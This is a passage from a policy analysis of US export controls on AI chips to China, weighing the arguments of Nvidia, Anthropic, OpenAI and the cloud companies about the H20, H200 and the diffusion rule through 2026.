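| Sales to China, including Hong Kong, in the last full financial year before the requirement | $17.1 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Share of the company's revenue | 13 percent | 24 percent |
| Revenue the company expected to lose | $10.5 billion over two quarters | $1.5 billion in 2025 |

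Most of AMD's Chinese revenue came from ordinary processors and graphics chips, which the requirement did not cover. Nvidia depended more on its AI chips. Before the October 2023 controls, China and a few smaller destinations had supplied 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended in April 2025 show that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of its total revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose $8 billion more in sales the next quarter. One customer outside China bought about $650 million of H20s.

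Huang's estimate of the whole opportunity was much larger. In August 2025 he told analysts that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year, and might grow by 50 percent a year, if the company could offer "competitive products". At Nvidia's pace of sales at the time, $50 billion was more than a quarter of its annual revenue. H20 sales had been heading for about $7 billion a quarter before the ban, or $28 billion a year, so a large part of the $50 billion depended on permission to sell better chips.

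### Can China be both self-sufficient and dependent?

Huang's claim that China will have enough chips anyway is hard to reconcile with his claim that American sales keep Chinese developers tied to American technology. If Huawei's chips are good enough to make the controls pointless, Chinese developers can do without Nvidia's, but if those developers still need Nvidia's chips, the controls are denying them something valuable. Patel raised a version of this objection with him in the interview.

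Both claims can be true if Huawei's chips are adequate but worse than Nvidia's. Chinese companies would then manage without Nvidia, at a higher cost, and would still choose Nvidia when they could. This seems the most sensible reading of Huang's position, and it makes the decline in Nvidia's market share a real loss for the United States. But it also means that each Nvidia chip saves a Chinese company money and electricity, which it can spend on more AI. A sale would then help Chinese AI today and hold back Huawei over the longer term, and the case for selling holds only if the second effect is larger.

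That depends a good deal on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei has chips to spare, each chip Nvidia sells probably replaces one of Huawei's. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Chinese companies will buy Nvidia's chips in addition to Huawei's, and Huawei will lose no revenue. Huang's claim that China has plenty of chips therefore supports both his view that the controls are futile and his view that sales would take business from Huawei.

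Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold cars and phones in China for years without locking in their customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'nearly lost his composure'*, Patel was playing devil's advocate and had said he did not know whether selling chips to China was a good idea. *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), which summarizes another excerpt, reports that Huang called the assumption that Nvidia would lose China anyway "a losing mindset".

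CUDA makes Nvidia's chips harder to replace than iPhones, which strengthens the case for selling them to China. Someone who switches from an iPhone to a Huawei phone has little to rewrite, while a company that replaces thousands of Nvidia chips may need months of engineering. But the largest AI developers are the best equipped to do that work. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Alibaba and ByteDance also have large engineering teams, and their government wants them to switch. CUDA probably does more to keep universities and small companies on Nvidia's chips, but they buy far fewer of them.

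In July 2025, Huang himself weakened the case for making China dependent on American chips. When the CNN host Fareed Zakaria asked about Chinese military use of the chips, Huang replied that the military could not rely on them because the United States might cut off the supply at any time. That is a reasonable answer about the military, but a Chinese internet company can reason the same way, and the US government had just cut off the H20. Nvidia could reply that a steady policy of allowing sales would restore trust. The United States would then have to give up the threat of cutting off supply, which is much of what officials such as Lutnick hoped to gain from China's "addiction". A stable policy would better suit the aim Nvidia talks about more, which is making American technology the world standard.

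### Is there a chip Nvidia would not sell?

Huang's argument for selling the H20 also applies to newer chips. If selling an old chip keeps some developers on CUDA, selling a newer one should keep more of them and take more business from Huawei. On the August 2025 call, Kress said that Nvidia was still asking the government to approve Blackwell, its newest generation on sale, for China. Huang called approval "a real possibility" and justified it with the same points about developers and world standards that he had used for the H20.

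Neither Nvidia nor AMD named a level of chip performance at which the danger of selling to China would outweigh the commercial benefit. Nvidia accepted some limits on who could buy. It applied for licences customer by customer, and Huang noted that H20 approvals went to companies not on the US trade blacklist. But it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority.

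Huang's argument implies a limit on exports, because a chip only has to beat Huawei's best to keep Chinese customers. A government could accept his reasoning and still block chips that are much better than that. But the limit would rise each time Huawei improved, so the United States would end up selling China stronger chips because China had made progress. People who think that advanced AI is dangerous in itself, or decisive in war, would want a limit based on what a chip can do. Huang rejects their premise. When Patel quoted a comparison between selling chips and selling nuclear weapons, Huang replied that comparing AI to enriched uranium was "lunacy".

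The claim about research money is weak for Nvidia. In the quarter after the H20 ban, Nvidia returned $10 billion to shareholders, and its board then approved another $60 billion of share buybacks. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion, while its operating expenses, which include all its research and development, were $9.2 billion, according to Nvidia's results. A lack of Chinese revenue clearly did not limit its research budget. The claim is stronger for AMD, which expected to lose sales in 2025 equal to nearly a quarter of its 2024 research spending, though only the profit on those sales could have paid for research.

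### How Nvidia's position changed in 2026

Huang was still making the full case for exports in the spring of 2026, and in May he went to China with Trump (Fortune, 2026). The first sign of a retreat came that autumn, over rented chips. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The newspaper's five sources said that the condition applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff had passed it on verbally (Stan, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

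The reported condition was looser than the BIS rule that followed about two weeks later. If Nvidia measured the share by computing power, the owner of 100,000 H100s could still have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. The BIS rule set its limit at the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

Such a condition is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's main argument. A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia uses CUDA just as much as one who buys them, so by Huang's reasoning a cap on rentals would push developers towards Huawei. Nvidia did not say it had changed its mind, and in its statement about the report it repeated that America could not win the AI race unless its AI infrastructure won worldwide. Washington had been trying for years to close this route to American chips, and pressure from officials seems a likelier explanation for the condition than a new view of China within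 Nvidia.

Pressure over Megaspeed grew in the following days. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reported that Huang also left the board when he resigned on 12 November. Three days later, Bessent said that if Nvidia were a bank with such a record, regulators would already be inside and many executives would be out. *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) noted that the company had told shareholders in May that it had no chief compliance officer, although a board committee oversaw trade compliance.

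On 17 November Nvidia set up a separate board committee for national security and export controls, which will take advice from outside experts. Its chairman, Harvey Jones, said in Nvidia's announcement that advanced chips and superintelligence presented "unprecedented challenges for national security". Less than two years earlier, Finkle had described the same industry's products as mainstream computing. Jones promised to work with the government on a framework to protect security while innovation continued, but did not say which exports Nvidia would give up.

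Nvidia's finances now allow it to be more accommodating. Its revenue for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and only about 2 percent came from licensed sales to China. For the next quarter, the company forecast about $130 billion, with no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

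## Anthropic: the case for strict controls

Anthropic agrees with Nvidia that China has excellent engineers and plenty of electricity, but disagrees about chips. Huang thinks China will have enough whatever Washington does, while Anthropic expects a shortage lasting years and thinks those years will determine which countries control the most powerful AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, made this case in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, added more evidence and a list of requests.

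### More compute makes better models

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers use more compute to train them. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this while working at OpenAI. As an illustration, he wrote that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

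Chips still matter even as training gets cheaper. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, but developers spend the savings on training smarter models, which are worth much more to them. A company with ten times as many chips can use the same new methods and stay ahead.

Amodei was writing about a week after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that many people took as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had put the training cost of V3, the model underneath R1, at about $6 million, which Amodei thought was roughly normal. American developers had trained comparable models about a year earlier, and he expected costs to have fallen by a factor of three or four since then. He also judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind those models on the cost curve. The two estimates together imply that V3 should have cost about an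 eighth as much as the American models, and Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

DeepSeek also had a lot of chips. Amodei cited a report that it owned about 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and its weakened versions for China. He guessed that the main American companies had two to three times as many. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called DeepSeek's arrival among the leading developers a milestone but said people were "way overreacting".

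### Why chips matter most now

Amodei thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that several American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, he feared it would devote more of its AI to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. Without Chinese access to the chips, the United States and its allies would be ahead for a while, and they might make that lead last by using their AI to build better AI.

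He thought smugglers could not close a gap of that size, because they might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He considered legal sales of weakened chips a bigger problem and called for a ban on the H20. According to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025), Anthropic named the chip again in a March submission to the White House. The government restricted it a month later.

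In its April comment, Anthropic cited press reports that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024 and that Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million more before the ban. Measured by TPP, 2.3 million H20s equal about 345,000 H100s.

### The evidence that China is short of chips

Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said the embargo on advanced chips was his company's main constraint. He estimated that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same result.

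This seems to conflict with Amodei's essay, which said DeepSeek was not much more short of resources than its American competitors. Both can be true if DeepSeek had enough chips for the models of 2024 but not for the much larger ones Amodei expected next.

The comment also compared the power efficiency of Nvidia's and Huawei's chips.

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Power, in watts | Trillion operations a second per watt | Efficiency relative to the A100 |
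|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 2.67 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 | 1.33 |

Huawei started slightly ahead on this measure but then improved by only 14 percent while Nvidia improved by 167 percent, leaving Huawei's 910C half as efficient as Nvidia's GB200. But China can tolerate low efficiency more easily than any other weakness. Anthropic's own head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee in December that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

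Anthropic's production figures are more persuasive. It cited an estimate that only 20 percent of Ascend 910B chips were made without defects, with no improvement between 2020 and 2025. Export restrictions also keep Chinese factories from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips.

To show the controls' effect on AI models, Anthropic cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers about threefold. At those rates, the gap more than quadruples in three years. Anthropic said the controls had "seemingly" caused the Chinese slowdown. They may have prolonged it, but they can't have started it, because it began almost a year before the first broad controls of October 2022.

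Anthropic also warned that by 2027 training could cost ten times as much on older, export-compliant chips as on current ones, because American chips would keep improving while a fixed limit capped the performance of those sold to China. Elsewhere in the comment, Anthropic wrote that chip performance doubles about every two years. At that pace, a tenfold gap would take more than six years to open. The forecast is still plausible for a chip like the H20, which started with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it doesn't apply to Chinese companies that rent or smuggle Nvidia's best chips or buy from Huawei.

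### What Anthropic asked for in April 2025

Anthropic wanted the government to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule. It applauded the H20 ban and credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundations of the controls. In January, Nvidia had praised the same administration as a model for freer exports.

Anthropic made three main requests. One would have loosened the rule for second-tier countries with good security, letting them obtain more chips by signing agreements with the US government to prevent smuggling. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign such an agreement before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would also have to match US export controls, act against smuggling or remote access by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

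Anthropic also asked for a lower limit, then 1,700 H100s, on the orders that second-tier buyers could place without a licence, but it did not propose a number. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary Anthropic published the next day, explains that smugglers could split a large purchase into several orders just under the limit. Anthropic's remaining request was more money for BIS to enforce the rules.

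Anthropic urged the administration not to pause the rule or move the 15 May deadline while it considered changes. Anthropic wrote that Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips and that powerful AI might be only 18 to 36 months away. BIS abandoned the rule two weeks later.

Part of Anthropic's comment had little to do with China. The company feared that cheap energy and subsidies abroad would draw data centres away from the United States, as had happened with solar panel and battery manufacturing, and that the country might depend on foreign computing power within three to five years. The rule's caps would keep more data centre construction at home. That is a reason to support the caps as industrial policy, but a much weaker reason to limit sales to allies such as Poland or Switzerland on security grounds.

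### The response to the H20 reversal

In July, the administration promised to license the H20 again, and Anthropic objected in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. The company welcomed most of the plan, including the passage on denying adversaries advanced computing power, but said H20 sales contradicted that passage.

Anthropic mainly argued that the H20's fast memory had become more valuable because newer reasoning models give better answers when they do more computing on each question. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but it could not make enough of them, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. By this account, the H20, which Trump would soon call obsolete, was the best chip available to China for running reasoning models, a fast-growing use of AI.

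Anthropic also predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would keep pursuing self-reliance despite the sales. Sacks's argument about Huawei assumed the opposite. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* described China as on a mission to end its dependence on the United States, and Beijing soon pressured companies to avoid the H20, which supported Anthropic's prediction. That pressure also meant that China got far fewer chips from the reversal than Anthropic had feared.

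On 2 December 2025, six days before Trump approved the H200, Chhabra asked senators to block exports of chips in that class from any manufacturer. He wanted no exports of any chip close in performance to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. He also said the Biden administration had acted too slowly. In January 2026, Amodei called the H200 sales "a big mistake", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

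### How much depends on the timing forecast

Anthropic's case depends on very powerful AI arriving before China can make enough good chips. If it does, the controls restrict China during the years that matter most, and any Chinese chip industry they encourage comes too late. Otherwise, American companies lose sales and the United States gains little.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, complained in his newsletter ChinAI that powerful AI is always two years away. His post, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, noted that Amodei's essay had named 2026–2027, while Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, set its scenarios in 2028. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic expected the systems to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. But Amodei's estimate has slipped. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI could be two years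 away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the scaling laws probably needed to hold for only "a year or two longer". The middle of his range had moved from about the start of 2027 to about the end of that year.

A delay of a year or two barely weakens the argument if Chinese chipmaking is as far behind as Anthropic believes. The May paper cited an analysis in which Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra had described a larger gap, with American chips about four times as capable as China's best and American output probably about 100 times as large. That is a ratio of roughly 400 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 for the paper's 2026 figure. By either estimate, China is several years from making enough chips.

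A ten-year delay would be more serious. Ding argued that the drawbacks of the controls grow over such a period, because China has time to build its own advanced chips and supply chains that later controls can't restrict.

### Have Chinese developers fallen behind?

In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 performed close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. Sixteen months later, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead. The lead had not clearly widened, which fits poorly with Anthropic's view that chips are decisive.

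Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers found ways round the controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the controls did not then prevent. Anthropic also blamed distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. It accused Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

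This explanation could become impossible to refute, because supporters can take a Chinese lag as evidence that the controls are working and Chinese progress as evidence that they need tightening. But Anthropic's figures never implied a very long lead. Suppose that training costs fall fourfold a year, everyone learns the new methods at once, and a Chinese company's stock of chips stays the same. With half as many chips as an American competitor, the company would need 6 months to match the competitor's current model. With a third as many, it would need about 9.5 months. Those are roughly the ratios Amodei gave for DeepSeek, and the results are close to the lag he described.

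The May paper cited an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China. By the same calculation, China would lag by about 21 months, or just under a year if its computing power also tripled annually. Anthropic's stated goal was a lead of 12 to 24 months. So even by Anthropic's own reasoning, strict controls would only delay Chinese developers' access to powerful AI by a year or two.

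### What a lead of a year or two is worth

Anthropic's best example of why even a few months' lead matters in cybersecurity is Claude Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking ability. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argued, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

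The military argument is less certain. Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Ding replied that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also disputed Amodei's assumption that China would be better at using equally good AI, noting that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He conceded that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, the possibility Anthropic takes most seriously.

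Anthropic believes that a comfortable American lead would also make AI safer. It argues that in a close race, companies would rush to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. The May paper noted that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Ding doubted that a large lead would necessarily improve safety, and pointed out that stricter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

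China might also steal a powerful model instead of building one. A commenter on the LessWrong forum argued under *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* that several countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. The discussion also included the possibility that the thieves would lack the chips to run enough copies to compete. If so, controls on chips suited to running models, such as the H20, would still be useful after a theft.

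### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang objected that the controls send Chinese customers and their money to Huawei. Anthropic replied that Beijing had started its main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund, years before the controls. It also quoted an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency, though an executive who wants American chips has good reason to dismiss it.

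The reply about state programmes is only partly convincing. It shows that the Chinese government would have supported domestic chips anyway, but Alibaba and ByteDance had much less reason to buy them while they could get Nvidia's. Anthropic's argument that Huawei's problem is production is more convincing. Extra orders don't help a company much if its suppliers lack the machines to fill them, and the May paper added that China cannot make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

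Controls on chipmaking equipment are essential to Anthropic's argument. A ban on American chips would send Chinese customers to Huawei, and if Chinese factories could buy the machines they need, Huawei would be able to meet that demand.

Others argued that scarcity would make Chinese engineers more inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the controls might be accelerating China's progress by encouraging efficient methods. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. The May paper added that researchers need computing power to find better methods, because they have to run many experiments. That is a good answer for the most advanced models, but it is less reassuring about any particular dangerous ability, because at the rate Amodei estimates costs are falling, a model that costs $100 million to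 train today would cost about $6 million in two years.

### How Anthropic's requests changed in 2026

By May 2026 Anthropic had stopped asking for the diffusion rule's country caps. It wanted the government to close the routes Chinese developers were using: smuggling, data centres abroad and gaps in the equipment controls. It also wanted Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. The November BIS rule on rented chips partly met the request on foreign data centres.

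The company's tone on exports to friendly countries had also changed. It now encouraged the administration to promote American chips and models around the world, to leave Chinese suppliers less room to expand. In 2025 it had warned against letting data centres move abroad, but Anthropic said on its policy page in 2026 that it was exploring sites in other democratic countries. Its position on China stayed the same. In his June essay, Amodei called for democracies to share supply chains, deny adversaries access to them and tighten chip controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He described export controls in the essay as one of several measures that kept options open but were "not enough".

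Anthropic also turned to Congress, where a law would be harder to reverse than a BIS decision. Amodei met Republican members of the Senate banking committee and Elizabeth Warren in February, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported. By September Anthropic was supporting three bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress, and allow time for a review, before it could approve licences to sell sensitive chips to adversaries.
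- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, asked lawmakers to remove all three provisions from the annual defence bill, arguing that they would damage America's position in world markets. Anthropic left the council in response, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

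## OpenAI and the cloud companies: open allied markets, keep China out

OpenAI and several large cloud companies broadly agreed with Anthropic about China and with Nvidia about most other countries. They wanted to keep China from getting advanced chips without limiting how many went to countries such as Poland, Israel and India. Cloud companies rent out computing power, and they build many of their data centres abroad because a machine near the customer responds faster. A limit on chips in Poland would therefore have reduced how much computing power they could sell there.

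### OpenAI's larger first tier

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions on its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, replied on 13 March. He proposed keeping the diffusion rule's three tiers but sorting countries into them differently.

The first tier would include American allies, along with other countries that committed to "democratic AI" and posed a fairly low risk of diversion. OpenAI described that commitment as using AI in ways that gave citizens more freedom. The second tier would contain only countries that had failed to stop controlled chips or other American technology from reaching third-tier countries. The third tier would be China and a few countries aligned with it, which would remain under strict controls.

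This reversed the Biden administration's default, which put a country in the second tier unless BIS chose it for the first. Portugal and Switzerland would presumably have moved to the first tier, and countries left in the second would have had a published way to join it.

The scheme had no rule for classifying a country with no record of diversion and no interest in democratic AI. Some of the Gulf monarchies where these companies had data-centre projects could have fit that description. The US government would have set out the democratic principles, so officials could probably have decided such cases as they liked.

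OpenAI also asked the government to abolish the country caps and suggested relying on security conditions instead. Data centres would have to avoid ties with the military and intelligence services of third-tier countries, keep out Chinese equipment such as Huawei's chips, and protect model weights from theft. Second-tier buyers could get advanced chips if they met these conditions and added further protections, such as hardware features that make diversion harder.

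OpenAI borrowed this reasoning from business planning. It counted the whole world except China and its few allies as its total addressable market, meaning everyone who might buy a product. Its serviceable addressable market, the part a seller can realistically reach, was the countries that would prefer to build AI on "democratic rails". The government's task would be to get as many of those countries as possible to commit to American technology.

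BIS had decided how many chips a country could safely have based on the risk that they would be diverted. OpenAI focused on the customers America might win, and treated each country that went to Chinese suppliers as a loss for the US. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, but OpenAI left China out of its calculation from the beginning, so it had no Chinese revenue to weigh against the security risk.

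OpenAI wanted Washington to coordinate worldwide bans on Huawei's chips and other AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Its security conditions could also have barred data centres from using Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. OpenAI argued that Beijing could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over user data. This worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's own online service, but less so for a downloaded model, which can run on someone else's computers without sending data to China. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, whose models are free to download, so a ban on them would have helped OpenAI's business.

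OpenAI was closer to Anthropic on China than its later reputation might suggest. It proposed that the government consider extending the controls to chips needed for large-scale inference and for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. It did not name the H20, the obvious example.

### Microsoft's case against the caps

Microsoft had already asked for something similar in February. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, its president, Brad Smith, urged the administration to simplify the diffusion rule, remove the caps and take friendly countries out of the second tier. He would have kept the requirement to put chips in certified, secure data centres, and the restrictions meant to stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough money to approve applications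 quickly and catch smugglers.

A company that moves its work to Microsoft's cloud needs to know that it can buy more computing power in a few years. Smith's main complaint was that customers in second-tier countries had begun to doubt this and would look for other suppliers. He had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres in Poland, and he pointed out that workers in Indiana would make electrical generators for it.

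The Polish project doesn't show that the caps would have stopped much. At about $23,500 a chip, $700 million would buy only roughly 30,000 H100s even if Microsoft spent nothing on buildings, generators or other equipment. That is well under Poland's default cap of 50,000, which would not have applied to a validated company anyway. Microsoft also planned to spend more than half of that year's $80 billion AI infrastructure budget in the United States, in line with the rule's requirement that the company keep at least half of its AI computing power there. In January it had said it was "confident" about complying, according to SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules*.

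But Smith's complaint could hold even if the caps had no immediate effect. A Polish bank could not know how much of Microsoft's allowance other customers would use by 2028, or whether a future administration would lower it. It might reasonably prefer a supplier without a quota, if one existed.

At a hearing on 8 May, after the administration had said it would rescind the rule, Smith repeated his request for a revised rule that kept the security standards, in written testimony published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Reuters' *AI execs say US must increase exports, improve infrastructure to beat China* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applauded the decision to rescind the rule. His position went further than OpenAI's March proposal to amend it, although he accepted the need for some constraints, according to Tiber Creek Group (2025).

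### Google and Oracle

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google supported the security goals of the controls but complained that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. It did not say what those burdens were, but promised a detailed analysis by the comment deadline of 15 May. BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May. Google also asked for faster licensing, more resources for BIS, and AI tools to help the agency monitor supply chains and catch smugglers.

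Oracle objected to almost everything in the rule. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, attacked a draft before publication. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) predicted that the rule would be one of the most destructive regulations ever to hit the American technology industry and would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80 percent. That figure is hard to believe as a share of sales, because the United States was a huge market for AI chips and the rule did not limit purchases there.

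A month later, Glueck (2025) discussed the final version in *America Last?*. It let a cloud company put at most 25 percent of its computing power in second-tier countries, and at most 7 percent in any one of them. Dividing 25 by 7 gives about 3.6, and Glueck concluded that the rule effectively shrank 143 countries to three and a half. This is a mistake, because 7 percent was only a maximum. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, or 5,000 in each of 50 countries.

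He had a better point about how the allowance grew. If a cloud company installed more chips in the United States, even for video games, it could send more abroad. But buying more chips for Texas doesn't make a company's chips in Malaysia any harder to smuggle. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep most computing power in America, which was another of the rule's aims.

Glueck also criticised the security standards that Microsoft wanted to keep. Validated companies had to meet FedRAMP High, a set of requirements for protecting sensitive US government data. Glueck wrote that no data centre abroad met it, because one provision requires the site to be under US jurisdiction. If BIS had applied that provision literally, no foreign data centre could have qualified, even in Britain or Japan. Cloud companies therefore disagreed about whether the conditions were a sensible replacement for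 the caps or a second barrier.

| Company | Diffusion rule | Country limits | Security conditions | Chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keep three tiers, enlarge the first | Abolish caps | Keep them, with extra protections in the second tier | Keep strict controls, consider adding inference chips |
| Microsoft | Revise | Abolish caps, move allies out of the second tier | Keep | Keep advanced technology from adversaries |
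| Google | Concerned about burdens on cloud providers | No specific proposal in its March submission | Strengthen BIS and action against smuggling | Support for security goals in general terms |
| Oracle | Withdraw it and consult the industry | Reject the allocations | Replace broad standards with rules for risky uses | Keep large quantities of the latest chips out |

Michael Intrator, chief executive of the AI cloud company CoreWeave, made a similar argument at the May hearing. He asked for controls aimed precisely at proven threats and warned that badly designed ones would help foreign competitors.

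### Would customers have turned to China?

The companies' case depends on the idea that countries unable to buy American chips would buy Chinese ones. Smith told senators that 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States and 18 percent in China, so the other 78 percent would largely decide who won. He compared AI to telecoms. Western companies had built the early equipment and set the standards, but Huawei, helped by Chinese subsidies, sold so much in developing countries that their networks came to be built on its products. Replacing a network is expensive, so the first seller has a lasting advantage.

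This uses the Huawei example better than Huang does, because it concerns the countries where Huawei displaced Western suppliers. But Huawei could make enough telecoms equipment to supply those countries, whereas Smith himself testified that China was offering developing countries subsidised access to "scarce" chips. If Huawei produces only 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, as an analysis cited by Anthropic estimated, and Chinese companies want most of it, little would be left for India or Brazil.

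Glueck answered, as Huang did, that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. That doesn't help if there aren't enough chips. He made a stronger argument about the longer term, that foreign customers would fund the expansion of Chinese chip production and Beijing would have less need to subsidise it. Countries also choose suppliers for political reasons and might accept a small Chinese data centre now in the expectation of larger ones later. The danger to American companies was probably real over ten years but exaggerated for the two or three years that the caps covered.

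### What the companies said about the H20 and H200

A company's opposition to the diffusion rule does not show what it thought about selling chips to China. Microsoft, Google and Oracle stated the positions above before the government restricted H20 sales in April 2025 and reopened them that summer.

Their general statements don't settle the question either. Microsoft supported keeping "advanced AI technology" from adversaries, but Nvidia and Anthropic disagreed about whether the H20 was advanced enough to matter. Glueck wanted to deny China large quantities of "latest-generation" chips. The H200 was one generation behind when Trump approved it in December, so this view was compatible with the sale. But Glueck also wrote that the US should stop China from getting American chips to speed up new frontier models, which is a reason to oppose the sale.

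Altman met reporters in San Francisco in mid-August, days after BIS began issuing H20 licences (Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China as grid strains*). He said he was worried about China and that it could probably build inference capacity faster than the United States. When a reporter asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer chips reached China, he replied, "My instinct is that doesn't work," according to Asianet Newsable. He said the government might control "maybe not the right thing", and that people might build their own chip factories or find workarounds (The Standard, *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*).

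Altman's remark sounds like Huang's position, and it fits awkwardly with OpenAI's proposal five months earlier to consider controlling more chips. The two are compatible if he meant that banning a few products would not be enough. OpenAI's March submission had also suggested controlling the components used to make AI chips, which would address his point about factories. Altman was giving his instinct about whether controls work, and he did not say that the government was right to license the H20.

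OpenAI wrote to the White House again on 27 October, calling for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year and warning about China's lead in electricity (Lehane, 2025). The letter did not mention the H20, country tiers or chip sales to China. It mentioned export controls only in a request that BIS let companies do safety testing in sensitive fields without a long licensing process. The letter doesn't show whether OpenAI had no objection to the H20 sales or had one and chose not to raise it. Lehane sent it six weeks before Trump approved the H200.

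Google DeepMind's chief executive said at Davos in January 2026, six weeks after the H200 decision, that Chinese technology was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Supporters of export controls could cite such a narrow lead as a reason to deny China better chips, and opponents could cite it as evidence that denying them has achieved little.

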